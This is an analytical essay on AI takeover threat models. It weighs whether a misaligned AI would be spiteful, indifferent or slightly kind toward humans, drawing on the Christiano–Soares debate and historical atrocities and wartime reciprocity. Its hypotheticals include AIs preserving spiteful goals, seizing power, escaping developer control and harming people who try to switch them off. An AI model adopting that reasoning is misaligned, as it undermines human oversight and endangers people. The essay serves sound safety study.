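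An AI could also learn spite by imitating people in its training data who retaliate when they have nothing to gain. And it could learn a sensible rule about punishment that goes wrong in new circumstances. Suppose the agents in a training game cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Nobody betrays anyone, so nobody carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its harshness. If the agents later meet others who do betray them, the punishment could be grossly excessive. Macé and colleagues see a possible parallel in human revenge, which often exceeds what deterrence requires, and in religious beliefs that condemn sinners to eternal torment.

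Spite makes destructive conflict more likely even when neither side initially wants a fight. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of resources and can settle for 50 each. One considers demanding 60. If the other refuses, they go to war, which destroys 20 units and leaves each side with 40 on average. If the first agent cares only about its own share, it gains on average by making the demand when the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it also subtracts half a unit for every unit the other side holds, it values the settlement at 25, a successful demand at 40 and war at 20, so it will risk war for any chance of success above 25 per cent.

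Unlike terror or experimentation, spite would persist once the AI was secure, because the AI would want to harm others as an end in itself. It would probably try to keep that preference, since agents generally have reason to preserve their goals. More power would make the preference easier to satisfy.

The argument is theoretical. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can reliably influence the goals of an AI whose training has otherwise failed. They propose training on fewer zero-sum games and filtering vindictive examples out of the training data. A less spiteful AI might get worse terms from ruthless rivals, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

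They also observe that few people want to impose large costs on everyone, while a desire to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere. Since human evolution involved much competition, this gives some reason to expect that an AI shaped by similar pressures would be spiteful towards particular enemies or offenders rather than towards everybody. It could still be spiteful towards people who tried to switch it off, if it counted them as offenders.

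### Human and AI tyrants

If cruelty mostly requires a motive that an indifferent AI would lack, a human dictator equipped with AI could be worse than an AI that took power for itself. Davidson (2025) leans towards this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers work hard to reward AIs for kindness and honesty. He also thinks humans are more likely than AIs to act from sadism or revenge.

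The relevant comparison is between a human and an AI that have seized power, and both are probably worse than average. Davidson admits that this could count more heavily against the AI. If the values of possible AIs vary more widely than those of humans, the AIs bad enough to take over may be very bad. But he thinks an AI's decision to seize power would depend mainly on whether it had learned to accept human control and respect the law. Training could fail to teach that and still give the AI fairly decent values.

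*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) collects evidence that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were sadistic as well as ruthless. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said that Hitler watched the film again and again. Filming an execution can help frighten other plotters, but watching the film repeatedly in private doesn't serve that purpose. With advanced technology, a ruler like this could cause far more suffering, and perhaps stay in power indefinitely.

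Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in rulers who did great harm, and that political instability or extreme ideology may matter more than personality. Ideology can also make people cruel without sadism. *David Althaus's Shortform* points out that fanatics may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer, and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers. This is the moral violence described in the last section, with many more victims.

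Some dictators might become less cruel once their power was secure. Davidson notes that ambitious people often mistreat others to get or keep power, and would have less reason to do so once they ruled the world and could have anything they wanted. Such a ruler would no longer need terror, much as an AI would not, but any sadism or fanaticism would remain.

evhub, a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, accepted its argument if giving AIs good values turns out to be easy, but expected it to be hard because developers increasingly reward AIs for completing tasks, whatever character this produces. Davidson concedes much of this in his own note. He expects such training to favour drives like efficiency and progress on the task, which might lead an AI to fill the future with things of no value to humans.

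Another commenter argued that an AI is far more likely than a person to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that. Someone replied that we can't judge this from history, because every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he relied on it. If he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity.

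The first commenter answered that most of what people want, beyond food and comfort, involves other people. They want others to love them, admire them or cower before them, and machines imitating this would probably not satisfy them. If that is right, a human ruler would be more likely than an indifferent AI to leave people alive. But a ruler who wants people to cower has a reason to keep them frightened even when he needs nothing else from them. An indifferent AI in the same position would have no use for their fear. On cruelty alone, Davidson's case therefore seems stronger, provided the AI has not learned to be spiteful.

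## Sympathy as a restraint, and whether an AI would have any

If people could no longer obstruct a powerful AI or be useful to it, their safety would depend largely on whether it cared about them. David Hume imagined a similar situation, with people as the stronger side, in *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In his example, we live among creatures who can reason but are too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they would have to hand over anything we wanted. Our compassion and kindness would be "the only check" on our power.

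Hume used "justice" mainly to mean the rules of property, which he thought people keep because everyone gains from keeping them. The strong gain nothing by extending those rules to creatures who cannot retaliate. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls Hume's paragraph about such creatures controversial and identifies rough equality of power as the missing condition for justice. According to *Hume on Resentment*, the creatures are rational enough to obey, to give up their possessions and to resent their inferior status.

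Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position, and that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above Native Americans as humans are above animals. He wrote that they had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in how they treated them. So in his own example of people facing a much stronger power, compassion was the only restraint left, and it failed to protect them.

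### Distress and refusal in Police Battalion 101

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg whom Germany sent to occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the town of Józefów. Close to tears, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and more slipped away or asked for other duties once the shooting began. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it. The rest kept shooting until they had killed about 1,500 people.

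Many of the men who kept shooting were badly shaken and drank heavily that night. The men's distress saved hardly anyone, because whenever one dropped out, someone else did his share. Those who refused tended to say they were too weak for the work rather than that it was wrong, which let the others go on thinking of the killing as a test of toughness.

This distress may not have been sympathy. Browning notes that most of the men who quit spoke later of physical revulsion and gave no ethical reason. Daniel Goldhagen, who used the same judicial records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argued that the men hated Jews and were merely disgusted by the gore. The policemen had given their accounts to prosecutors in the 1960s, when they had good reason to play down any hatred and some reason to play up their distress. One of them said that he had shot only children, telling himself that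 they could not live without their mothers, whom the man beside him was shooting. If he was telling the truth, he felt pity for the children and used it to justify killing them.

The battalion's superiors dealt with the distress by changing the work. In later massacres they often left the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, while the policemen cleared the ghettos and loaded people onto trains for the death camp at Treblinka. Browning thinks this division of labour made killing much easier for the policemen. By the end of 1943 the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000 more.

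Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, watched a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941 and afterwards wanted a method that was easier on the killers. By the end of the year the SS was using vans that poisoned people with exhaust fumes. Gas had other advantages, including secrecy, and Germany had already used it to kill disabled patients, so the killers' distress was only one reason for the change. But Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, wrote that he was relieved to learn that gas would spare his men the bloodbaths.

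The feeling that troubled these men depended on seeing the victims, so an organization that wanted the victims dead could get around it. An AI that cared about people only when dealing with them directly would protect them just as poorly.

### Marshall's claim that soldiers avoid firing

The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical action, and often only 15 per cent. He thought one reason was that civilian life had taught them not to kill. If he was right, this inhibition is strong enough to stop most men even when an armed enemy is trying to kill them.

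The figures are probably unreliable. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had collected the statistics, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall on many interviews could not recall him asking who had fired. Even accurate figures would be weak evidence about sympathy, because a soldier may hold his fire when he sees no target or fears giving away his position. In any case, artillery and bomber crews did much of the killing in that war, and they rarely saw whom they hit.

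### Attachment and revenge

Sympathy is also partial, and attachment to one's own side can make people crueller to the other. The marine who shot a surrendering man did so because he cared about the friend he was avenging. Trapp, who had wept at Józefów, received orders two months later to shoot 200 people in reprisal for the killing of one of his sergeants. He tried to reduce the harm done to the local Poles and had 78 of them shot. Then he sent his men to a nearby ghetto, where they shot 180 Jews.

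An AI without sympathy would lack one restraint on cruelty, but also one motive for it, because an AI with no attachments would have no comrades to avenge. Losing the restraint would probably matter more to people who could do nothing to protect themselves. Sympathy has sometimes led the strong to make real sacrifices. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and paid the slaves nothing.

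### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI to have no sympathy that would help people. Christiano challenged this in a 2023 exchange of comments with Soares. He defined kindness as spending at least a small share of one's resources on getting existing weak agents what they want. Merely liking to have such creatures around would not count. Someone who only liked how cows look could do better with specially designed cow-shaped objects, but people care a little about whether actual cows get what they want. Christiano wrote that people kill cows for food but would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

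He argued that humans would together spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting whatever weak agents existed. The arithmetic looks right. The world produces a little over $100 trillion in goods and services a year. A millionth of that is about $100 million, and the RSPCA, a British animal charity, spends more than that on its own.

A powerful AI could have so many resources that a trillionth of them might give everyone now alive a good life. Anyone confident that an AI will kill everyone out of indifference therefore has to expect it to be at least a million times less kind than humans, our only example of an intelligent species. Christiano took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 per cent sure of this, and thought that was far too confident.

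He also thought that a mind with a messy mixture of preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose each preference has one chance in a thousand of being kind. A mind with n independent preferences then has at least one kind preference with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent when n is 1,000. That one preference could easily control more than a trillionth of the mind's resources. But the argument weakens if the preferences are correlated, as Christiano recognized. If the same training process leaves kindness out of all of them, having a thousand preferences makes kindness hardly more likely than having one.

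Christiano thought it fair to count humans as one example of a mind that turned out kind. Critics often object that this treats a human quirk as universal. Christiano agreed that the objection would hold for art, since we ask whether AIs will like art only because we happen to like it. But he argued that any species that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will be kind, even if the species itself is not.

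Finally, he argued that developers push AIs towards kindness by training them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and by rewarding them for treating people well. These pressures seem at least as direct as the ones that acted on our ancestors. But he accepted one important difference, which is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. He agreed that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

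Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. His reasons included war, a wrecked climate, and the possibility that AIs might care a little about people but fail to coordinate on sparing them. Spite was another reason, though he left it out of his argument about kindness because he was answering the claim that AIs would be indifferent. A trillionth of kindness would not help people if the same AI had a much stronger wish to hurt them. He also thought that bargaining and trade might give an AI better reasons to spare humans than its own kindness.

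### Soares's replies

Soares agreed that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying the preferences of weak agents in precisely the right way, but he doubted that an AI would do it that way. He called the disposition to satisfy those preferences "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other connotations.

Soares's first complaint was that pseudokindness is underdefined. An AI could satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, which might leave only the most careful people alive and well. It could go by what people say they want, what their choices suggest they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Soares asked what such an AI would do with a baby, whose preferences don't settle whether it should grow up.

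He also argued that a small preference can lose out to a similar but stronger one. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He would then spend nothing on the first project, even though it is cheap and he likes it. For this reason he doubted that humans are pseudokind even at the level of one part in a million. The RSPCA's work partly supports his argument, since it neuters cats and puts down animals it cannot rehome. It cares about these animals, but acts on its own view of what is good for them.

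Soares concluded that there are many ways to care about the preferences of weak agents and that most would not preserve people as they are. He guessed that people would end up dead, though he was not sure he would put the probability above 90 per cent.

Christiano thought this misrepresented how kindness works. Someone who tries to help a group of creatures and finds that they hate it normally tries something else. Most people would consult the creatures, learn that they did not want to die, and not kill them. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species debating whether humans would murder them all. One creature thinks humans might care just enough to leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that humans would insist on transforming their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano found the second creature's certainty unreasonable.

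Soares answered that the harm might come gradually. People's preferences are not very consistent, so they could approve of each step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who suddenly gain the power to commit themselves permanently. Another participant replied that anyone afraid of ruining a weaker species by helping it could leave it alone.

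That reply seems right about survival. Almost any way of finding out what people want would reveal that they want to stay alive, and an AI doesn't need a subtle theory of human good to avoid killing them. Soares has a better case about what happens to the survivors. By the end of the exchange he had moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but alter them to suit itself.

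An agent could give welfare a very high weight and still kill everybody if it did not mind whose welfare it was. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on "otherness and control in the age of AGI", points out that a utilitarian who wanted only as much pleasure as possible would, in theory and with enough power, replace inefficient human bodies with something that produced more of it. Carlsmith thinks that niceness means giving other agents' preferences some weight in themselves, and that it usually goes with respect for boundaries such as their bodies and property. The welfare weight in the land example therefore protects the inhabitants only because H measures what happens to *them*, and not to happier beings who might replace them.

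An AI might also drop its kindness when it thought about its own values. Soares has suggested that an AI might be kind only when a person is in front of its camera. If it noticed that it treated distant people differently, it could remove the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. Humans face the same choice. Some have extended their sympathy to strangers and animals, while others have found ways to feel less, and nobody knows which an AI would do.

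### Would an AI have the causes of human kindness?

Yudkowsky has long argued that human kindness came from a series of accidents that an AI would not share. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to his book with Soares, describes several of them. Our ancestors needed to predict other members of the tribe, whose brains were much like their own, so they could imagine themselves in another person's place and see what they felt. This is probably why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI does not start with a human body or brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

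The supplement also traces kindness to the limits of early human brains. Our ancestors could not work out exactly how closely they were related to everyone they met, so family feeling and friendship blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they became sociable might help only their relatives, in proportion to shared ancestry. Yudkowsky and Soares think culture mattered too. They credit the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God with an important part in ending slavery, and are not sure that people would have reached the same view without it. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think an AI is less likely to care than aliens are.

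*Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from the same supplement, compares kindness to swimming. A submarine moves through water without swimming, and an AI might similarly handle cooperation and trust without being kind.

Christiano had already answered a similar list in 2023, with about ten causes of kindness, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict others. He took the list's length as evidence against Yudkowsky, because if that many separate things make a species kinder, another species will probably have some of them, or others like them. He also pointed out that the sum of many independent factors usually varies less, relative to its size, than any one factor does, so humans are less likely to be an outlier.

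This depends on whether the causes add up or have to occur together. Suppose there are ten causes, each with an even chance of arising independently in a given species. About 95 per cent of species will have a little kindness if any three causes are enough, but only one in 1,024 will if all ten are necessary. Christiano's reading is more plausible for very small amounts of kindness, since people cared about some strangers long before anyone preached that all souls are equal. But the causes may share a source, such as growing up helpless among creatures with similar brains, in which case an AI could lack most of them at once.

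Christiano thought an AI would have its own causes of sympathy, such as imitating kind people and being rewarded for seeming kind. Yudkowsky replied that a trained mind often ends up wanting something other than what the training was for. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because these kept them alive, and that taste later led them to invent ice cream. An AI trained to please people might likewise come to want something that only resembled human happiness. Christiano objected that human kindness arose in the same way and still survived in a world very unlike the one that produced it. Neither man has shown that an AI's wants would diverge from the purpose of its training in the way his argument requires.

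### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares return to this dispute in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), also in their supplement. Their short answer is "Not in the way that matters." They reject the idea that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice and will leave people a generous share of the world. They argue that it might behave well for other reasons, which might not apply once it had far more options.

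They also doubt that an AI would pick up a little of every value mentioned in its training data. They suspect that absorbing values this way is a human habit connected with peer pressure and tribal life. If an AI did it with no bias towards the values people speak of fondly, it would care about Hell as much as about Heaven. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the hope that an AI would absorb human values from its training data, but developers try to create such a bias when they reward an AI for good behaviour.

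Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that preferences interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or give anaesthetic to animals that parasites are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter people. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animals. Both writers offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and neither expects an AI to care even this much.

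In several of the illustrations, people survive but don't live well. The restatement is therefore more convincing as an argument that a little care won't produce a good future than as an argument that everyone will die. Christiano's central claim was about death, and the restatement gives little reason to think that an AI that cared slightly about existing people would fail to keep them alive.

### How little care would be enough

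In the land example, sparing the inhabitants required a weight above 0.01 on their welfare. In general, the threshold is the amount of the goal given up divided by the welfare saved. Suppose that full success at the AI's goal scores 100 and that killing everyone would destroy 100 units of human welfare. An AI that gave human welfare a weight of a billionth would then spare people if doing so lowered its score by less than a billionth of the full 100.

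Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), estimates how much sunlight an AI would give up if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap to keep the Earth lit. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d, and it catches πr² ÷ 4πd² of the Sun's light. With r at 6,400 kilometres and d at 150 million kilometres, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under half a billionth.

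Keeping human bodies running takes much less. A body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion of them use 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. This leaves out the energy lost in growing food and everything else people need, but even a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly twenty times what humanity now uses.

An impatient AI might have to give up much more. If it valued success 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, the month's delay that Christiano expects from keeping the Earth habitable would make success worth about 0.9 per cent less to it.

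| What sparing people requires | Share of its goal the AI gives up | Weight of a millionth | Weight of a billionth | Weight of a trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building around them (the land example) | 1% | Kills or displaces them | Kills or displaces them | Kills or displaces them |
| A month's delay, for an impatient AI | 0.9% | Kills them | Kills them | Kills them |
| A gap in the collectors for sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Spares them | Spares them | Kills them |
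| Power for human bodies only | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Spares them | Spares them | Spares them |

The last two rows assume that the AI's success is proportional to the energy it collects from the Sun. If it also used billions of other stars, the sunlight would be an even smaller share, and delay would probably matter more. The table fits Christiano's remark that an AI kind at the level of a trillionth might store people's minds and revive them later, but that at a billionth he saw no need for anyone to die.

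The risk that people would interfere could also raise the threshold. If leaving people free created a one-in-a-million chance that they would build a rival which took half the AI's resources, it would reduce the AI's expected resources by half a millionth. An AI that gave people a weight of a billionth would not accept that loss. It might keep them alive but deny them computers, as long as supervising them took few enough resources.

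Humans treat farm animals much as the formula suggests. They spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but they also slaughter billions of animals, because cheap meat is worth far more to them than a millionth of their income. Such slight concern protects animals when people would gain almost nothing by hurting them, but it does little for the animals people want to eat.

Yudkowsky illustrates his view with the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. A stranger who asked him for $77, the same share of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light, should not expect to get it merely because Arnault is rich. Whether Arnault gives the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano could accept all of this, because an AI that gives human interests exactly zero weight will not leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, however small the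 gap is. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the weight would be zero.

### Evidence that could change their minds

The test for care, which asks an AI to make smaller and smaller sacrifices, cannot detect amounts of care as small as those in dispute. If an AI would not give up one cent of a $1,000 budget to save a weak agent from total loss, the weight it gives that agent would be below a hundred-thousandth, on a scale where the budget and the loss count equally. The weight could still be a billionth. Evidence about how AIs come to care, and whether they go on caring, would be more useful.

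Christiano has more or less said what would weaken his argument. If AIs lost their concern for others as developers trained them on hard, competitive tasks, he should expect less kindness from the most capable ones. He should also expect less if a trained AI's many preferences turned out to collapse into a few consistent goals, because kindness would be less likely to be one of them. A critic of his argument raised the possibility that AIs competing for resources would build successors with slightly less concern for humans each time. Over many generations, this might wear away even a very small preference for kindness.

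Soares and Yudkowsky should become less confident if AIs made sacrifices for weak agents they hadn't been trained to help, especially if the AIs asked those agents what they wanted and left them alone when they objected. The evidence would be stronger if this concern persisted as the AIs became more capable and after they had examined their own values. Researchers already measure some of models' kind and hostile traits, but a model can understand kindness and act kindly without valuing kindness. Studies of a model's internal workings might help if they showed that its representation of a person's suffering changes its decisions even when it expects no reward.

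If biologists found that animals with brains very unlike ours, such as octopuses, regularly help unrelated strangers, human kindness would look less like an accident of primate history. That would not be direct evidence about machines, but it would make the causes Yudkowsky lists look less essential to kindness.

The hardest thing to observe is how an AI would behave once nobody could stop it. The Europeans in Hume's example had laws against theft and murder, and many of them obeyed those laws at home, among people who could retaliate. An AI that developers can still retrain or switch off is in a similar position, so its good behaviour now is weaker evidence of sympathy than the same behaviour would be after it had escaped their control.

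## Reputation, reciprocity and dependence as restraints

An agent that gives people no weight may still leave them alone if harming them would set back its own goal. The victims might strike back, others might punish the agent or refuse to deal with it, or it might lose labour it needs. In the land example, these dangers lower the G of clearing the land (Option A) but leave w at zero. Before they are counted, clearing beats building around the inhabitants (Option B) by one unit, so an indifferent agent will build around them if they have more than a 5 per cent chance of doing 20 units of damage to the site.

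It will do so only if it can't disarm them first. If disarming them took half a unit, the agent would do that, clear the land and finish with 99.5. The power to retaliate protects people if it would survive a first strike, but otherwise it gives the agent one more reason to attack.

### Reciprocity in the laws of war

Wars between states are a good place to look for the effects of retaliation, because no police force can make either side obey the rules. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, the political scientist James Morrow (2009) studied compliance in twentieth-century wars. His finished dataset runs from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the book Morrow based on this work. For each pair of enemies, Morrow graded each side on a four-step scale from full compliance to noncompliance, separately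 for subjects such as prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and war at sea. He then estimated how much one side's grade depended on the other's. Because each side influences the other, a simple correlation would exaggerate the effect, so he used a statistical method that corrects for this.

The two sides' conduct was correlated, most strongly when both had ratified the relevant treaty, in which case responses in kind were 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases. If the enemy went from full compliance to none, a side's own conduct fell by about one step. Still, two enemies had different grades more often than the same one.

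Compliance depended just as much on the subject of the rule. It was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst, by about one step, on the treatment of civilians. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders hand it out, but anyone with a rifle can kill a civilian, and the enemy may not be able to tell whether a government ordered the killing. Morrow adds that civilians, unlike soldiers, often have no means of retaliating.

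Morrow found very little restraint that did not depend on reciprocity. When one side behaved well despite frequent major violations by the other, it usually had no way to retaliate, as with North Korea when its cities were bombed. A side seemed to have chosen not to retaliate in only seven cases, all about the treatment of the wounded. Morrow also points out that no leader draws support from enemy soldiers or civilians, so a leader who spares them does so for the benefit of his own side.

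In Morrow's data, a country's relative power made surprisingly little difference to how often it committed violations. Stronger states committed somewhat more when no treaty bound them, but the gap almost disappeared when both sides had ratified one. Retaliation could still be an important restraint, because even a weak state can take prisoners and mistreat them. All the states Morrow compared could do some harm to each other's soldiers, so we can infer little from his results about victims who have no way to retaliate.

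Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) reached a bleaker result in *Covenants Without the Sword*, which analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that governments that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians. This was true even of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had signed. Like Downes, they found that strategy mattered. Governments killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or counterinsurgency, and when they had expansive aims.

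Some of this disagreement comes from what the two studies measured. Valentino and colleagues counted civilian deaths, and Morrow also found that the law protected civilians least. But Morrow thought joint ratification helped most in areas where individual soldiers can easily break the rules, including the treatment of civilians, while Valentino and colleagues found no such benefit. At best, then, reciprocity gives civilians some indirect protection through a government that can respond on their behalf.

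Morrow's leading example is the contrast between Germany's treatment of Western and Soviet prisoners, which Chilton finds a clear illustration of the theory. Only the Soviet Union had not ratified the relevant treaties, but racial doctrine and the risk of retaliation differed too, so the contrast can't show that ratification was the cause. Chilton also looked for a mechanism in a survey experiment, reported in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

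### Why the rules lapsed in the colonies

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only between states that had joined it, and only if every belligerent had joined. In a discussion at Opinio Juris, *Mark Osiel, The End of Reciprocity* (2009), a reader quotes this clause as proof that the signatories had bound themselves on condition of reciprocity. Most African and Asian peoples could not meet this condition because European governments, which decided who could reciprocate, did not recognize them as states.

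Lawyers defended the exclusion in quite moderate language. According to the legal scholar Christiane Wilke, the American jurist Quincy Wright argued in the 1920s that people without a state had no legal remedy because the violence against them was the suppression of an insurgency, not an international war. Soldiers were blunter. MacDonald recounts that Dutch hardliners in Aceh, in Sumatra, held in the 1890s that international law was for "European situations" and did not cover a war with "an uncivilized nation".

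One explanation for why European armies did not follow the rules of war against colonial peoples is that these peoples could not retaliate in kind. They could ambush a patrol, but they could not burn villages in Europe or capture enough soldiers to make a government worry about how its prisoners were treated. The other explanation is that Europeans considered them "uncivilized", which meant both that they ranked below Europeans and that they would break the rules whatever Europeans did. European officers assumed this without ever having offered them the rules, and so saw nothing to gain by following the rules themselves.

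A few cases help to show whether restraint depended on the consequences of mistreating an enemy or on the enemy's perceived race and civilization. The British thought the Sikhs racially inferior but exchanged prisoners with them in the 1840s, when the Sikhs had a regular army and could take prisoners of their own. This suggests that the ability to retaliate mattered. The Boer republics had no seat at the Hague conference of 1899, yet the British Cabinet still worried about the conference's ban on expanding bullets when Britain fought them. This suggests that being white and "civilized" mattered even without a treaty. In Cyprus in the 1950s, British officials judged collective punishment unsuitable for "a more developed people", but Greece was also pressing the Cypriots' case at the United Nations, which may have contributed to the restraint.

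Joining the 1925 protocol against poison gas did not stop Italy from using mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which had also joined. The Ethiopians had no gas to use in reply, and the Italians regarded them as barbarians, so either the lack of a deterrent or contempt could explain the attacks.

MacDonald's grades for twentieth-century wars, on a four-step scale where 4 is worst, also fit a mixture of causes. States treated both civilians and prisoners worse in colonial wars than in wars with other states (3.5 against 3.0 for civilians, 3.3 against 2.8 for prisoners). The grades for inhumane weapons were nearly the same, 1.5 and 1.4. If fear of retaliation were the only restraint on using gas, colonial armies should have used it much more, though they often had no need of it. Fazal and Greene found a gap between European and other opponents that extends to violations of the law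 of war in general, but their variable cannot separate the effect of being labelled non-European from that of the lack of power that usually went with the label.

### The Congo Free State

Outsiders may still protect people who cannot retaliate, but they have to take on the burden of helping. Posner (2013), in *Human Rights, the Laws of War, and Reciprocity*, argues that this is why states comply less with human rights law than with the laws of war, since each state would prefer another to do the enforcing.

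Outsiders eventually restrained Leopold II, king of the Belgians, in the Congo Free State, which he held as his personal possession rather than as a Belgian colony. In 1884 and 1885, he persuaded the European powers and the United States to recognize his claim to the Congo basin. He had promised to allow free trade and to protect the inhabitants.

When the pneumatic tyre raised demand for rubber in the 1890s, Leopold's state claimed the forests where rubber vines grew wild. It worked some of them itself and leased others to companies in which it held shares. Villages had to deliver a fixed quota of rubber, and the agents earned more if they collected more. To make the men go into the forest, soldiers took their wives hostage until the rubber came in. They whipped or shot people in villages that fell short. Officers wanted a severed hand for each cartridge used, as proof that the soldier had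 not wasted it on hunting, and some soldiers cut hands from living people to make up the number.

Nobody knows how many people died in Leopold's Congo. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), estimated that the population fell by about ten million. A Belgian commission had guessed in 1919 that the population had fallen by half, and a 1924 census found about ten million people left. His estimate depends almost entirely on the commission's guess. If the population had fallen by a fifth, the same census would imply a loss of 2.5 million, and other historians prefer figures closer to that. Any total also includes deaths from sleeping sickness and smallpox, people who fled, and children who were never born, in addition to people killed by soldiers.

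Leopold depended on Congolese labour to gather rubber. But the companies did not need any particular villager to survive, and killing some people was a way of making others work. They also had little reason to preserve the workforce. Their agents came for a few years and lived partly on commission. The vines were running out, and Leopold expected cultivated rubber from plantations elsewhere to bring down the price, which gave him a reason to extract as much as he could before then.

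E. D. Morel, a clerk with a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships came back from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mainly officers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. The British consul Roger Casement travelled up the river in 1903 and collected testimony from villagers, and the British government published his report early in 1904. Morel then founded the Congo Reform Association. Its lectures drew large crowds and showed the missionary Alice Seeley Harris's photographs of mutilated people. Leopold sent out his own commission of inquiry, probably expecting it to clear him, but it largely confirmed the charges.

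The Congolese supplied the evidence and had no leverage. British churchgoers had little, but they could press a government that had more. Britain had helped to recognize Leopold's state and could threaten to withdraw that recognition. It could also complain that his monopoly broke the promise of free trade. Liverpool merchants cared about that complaint, and a government with colonies of its own was more comfortable making it than complaining of cruelty. Belgium was small and neutral and relied on British goodwill for its safety. Belgium could also take over the Congo without setting off a quarrel among the great powers.

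The Belgian parliament voted to annex the Congo in 1908. Leopold had the state's archives burned first, and Belgium took over the debts and promised him another 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. Britain withheld recognition until 1913, by which time the new administration had ended the worst of the rubber system. Forced labour continued in other forms. The campaign was also not the only reason for the improvement, since cheap plantation rubber would soon have ended the trade anyway.

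French companies across the river from Leopold's Congo ran a similar system of quotas and hostages. British reformers said far less about it, and Britain, which signed an entente with France in 1904, did not want to embarrass its partner. Horror at the crimes was therefore not enough to bring outside pressure. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an article on wars between states, similarly argues that governments spare civilians when they think third parties are likely enough to coerce them. Of the two powers, only Leopold's faced that prospect.

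An audience can also act only on what it learns. MacDonald reports that a French official complained that people at home got "upset a little too quickly" over colonial brutality. Colonial governments took care to limit what the public at home learned about it. Leopold kept the worst of his system from the European public for more than a decade.

### Thompson's model of a self-interested superintelligence

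The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks whether restraints like these could hold back an AI that gives human welfare zero weight. His AI is far more capable than people and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can either buy it or steal it. Thompson begins with an AI that governments can punish, then removes human advantages one by one.

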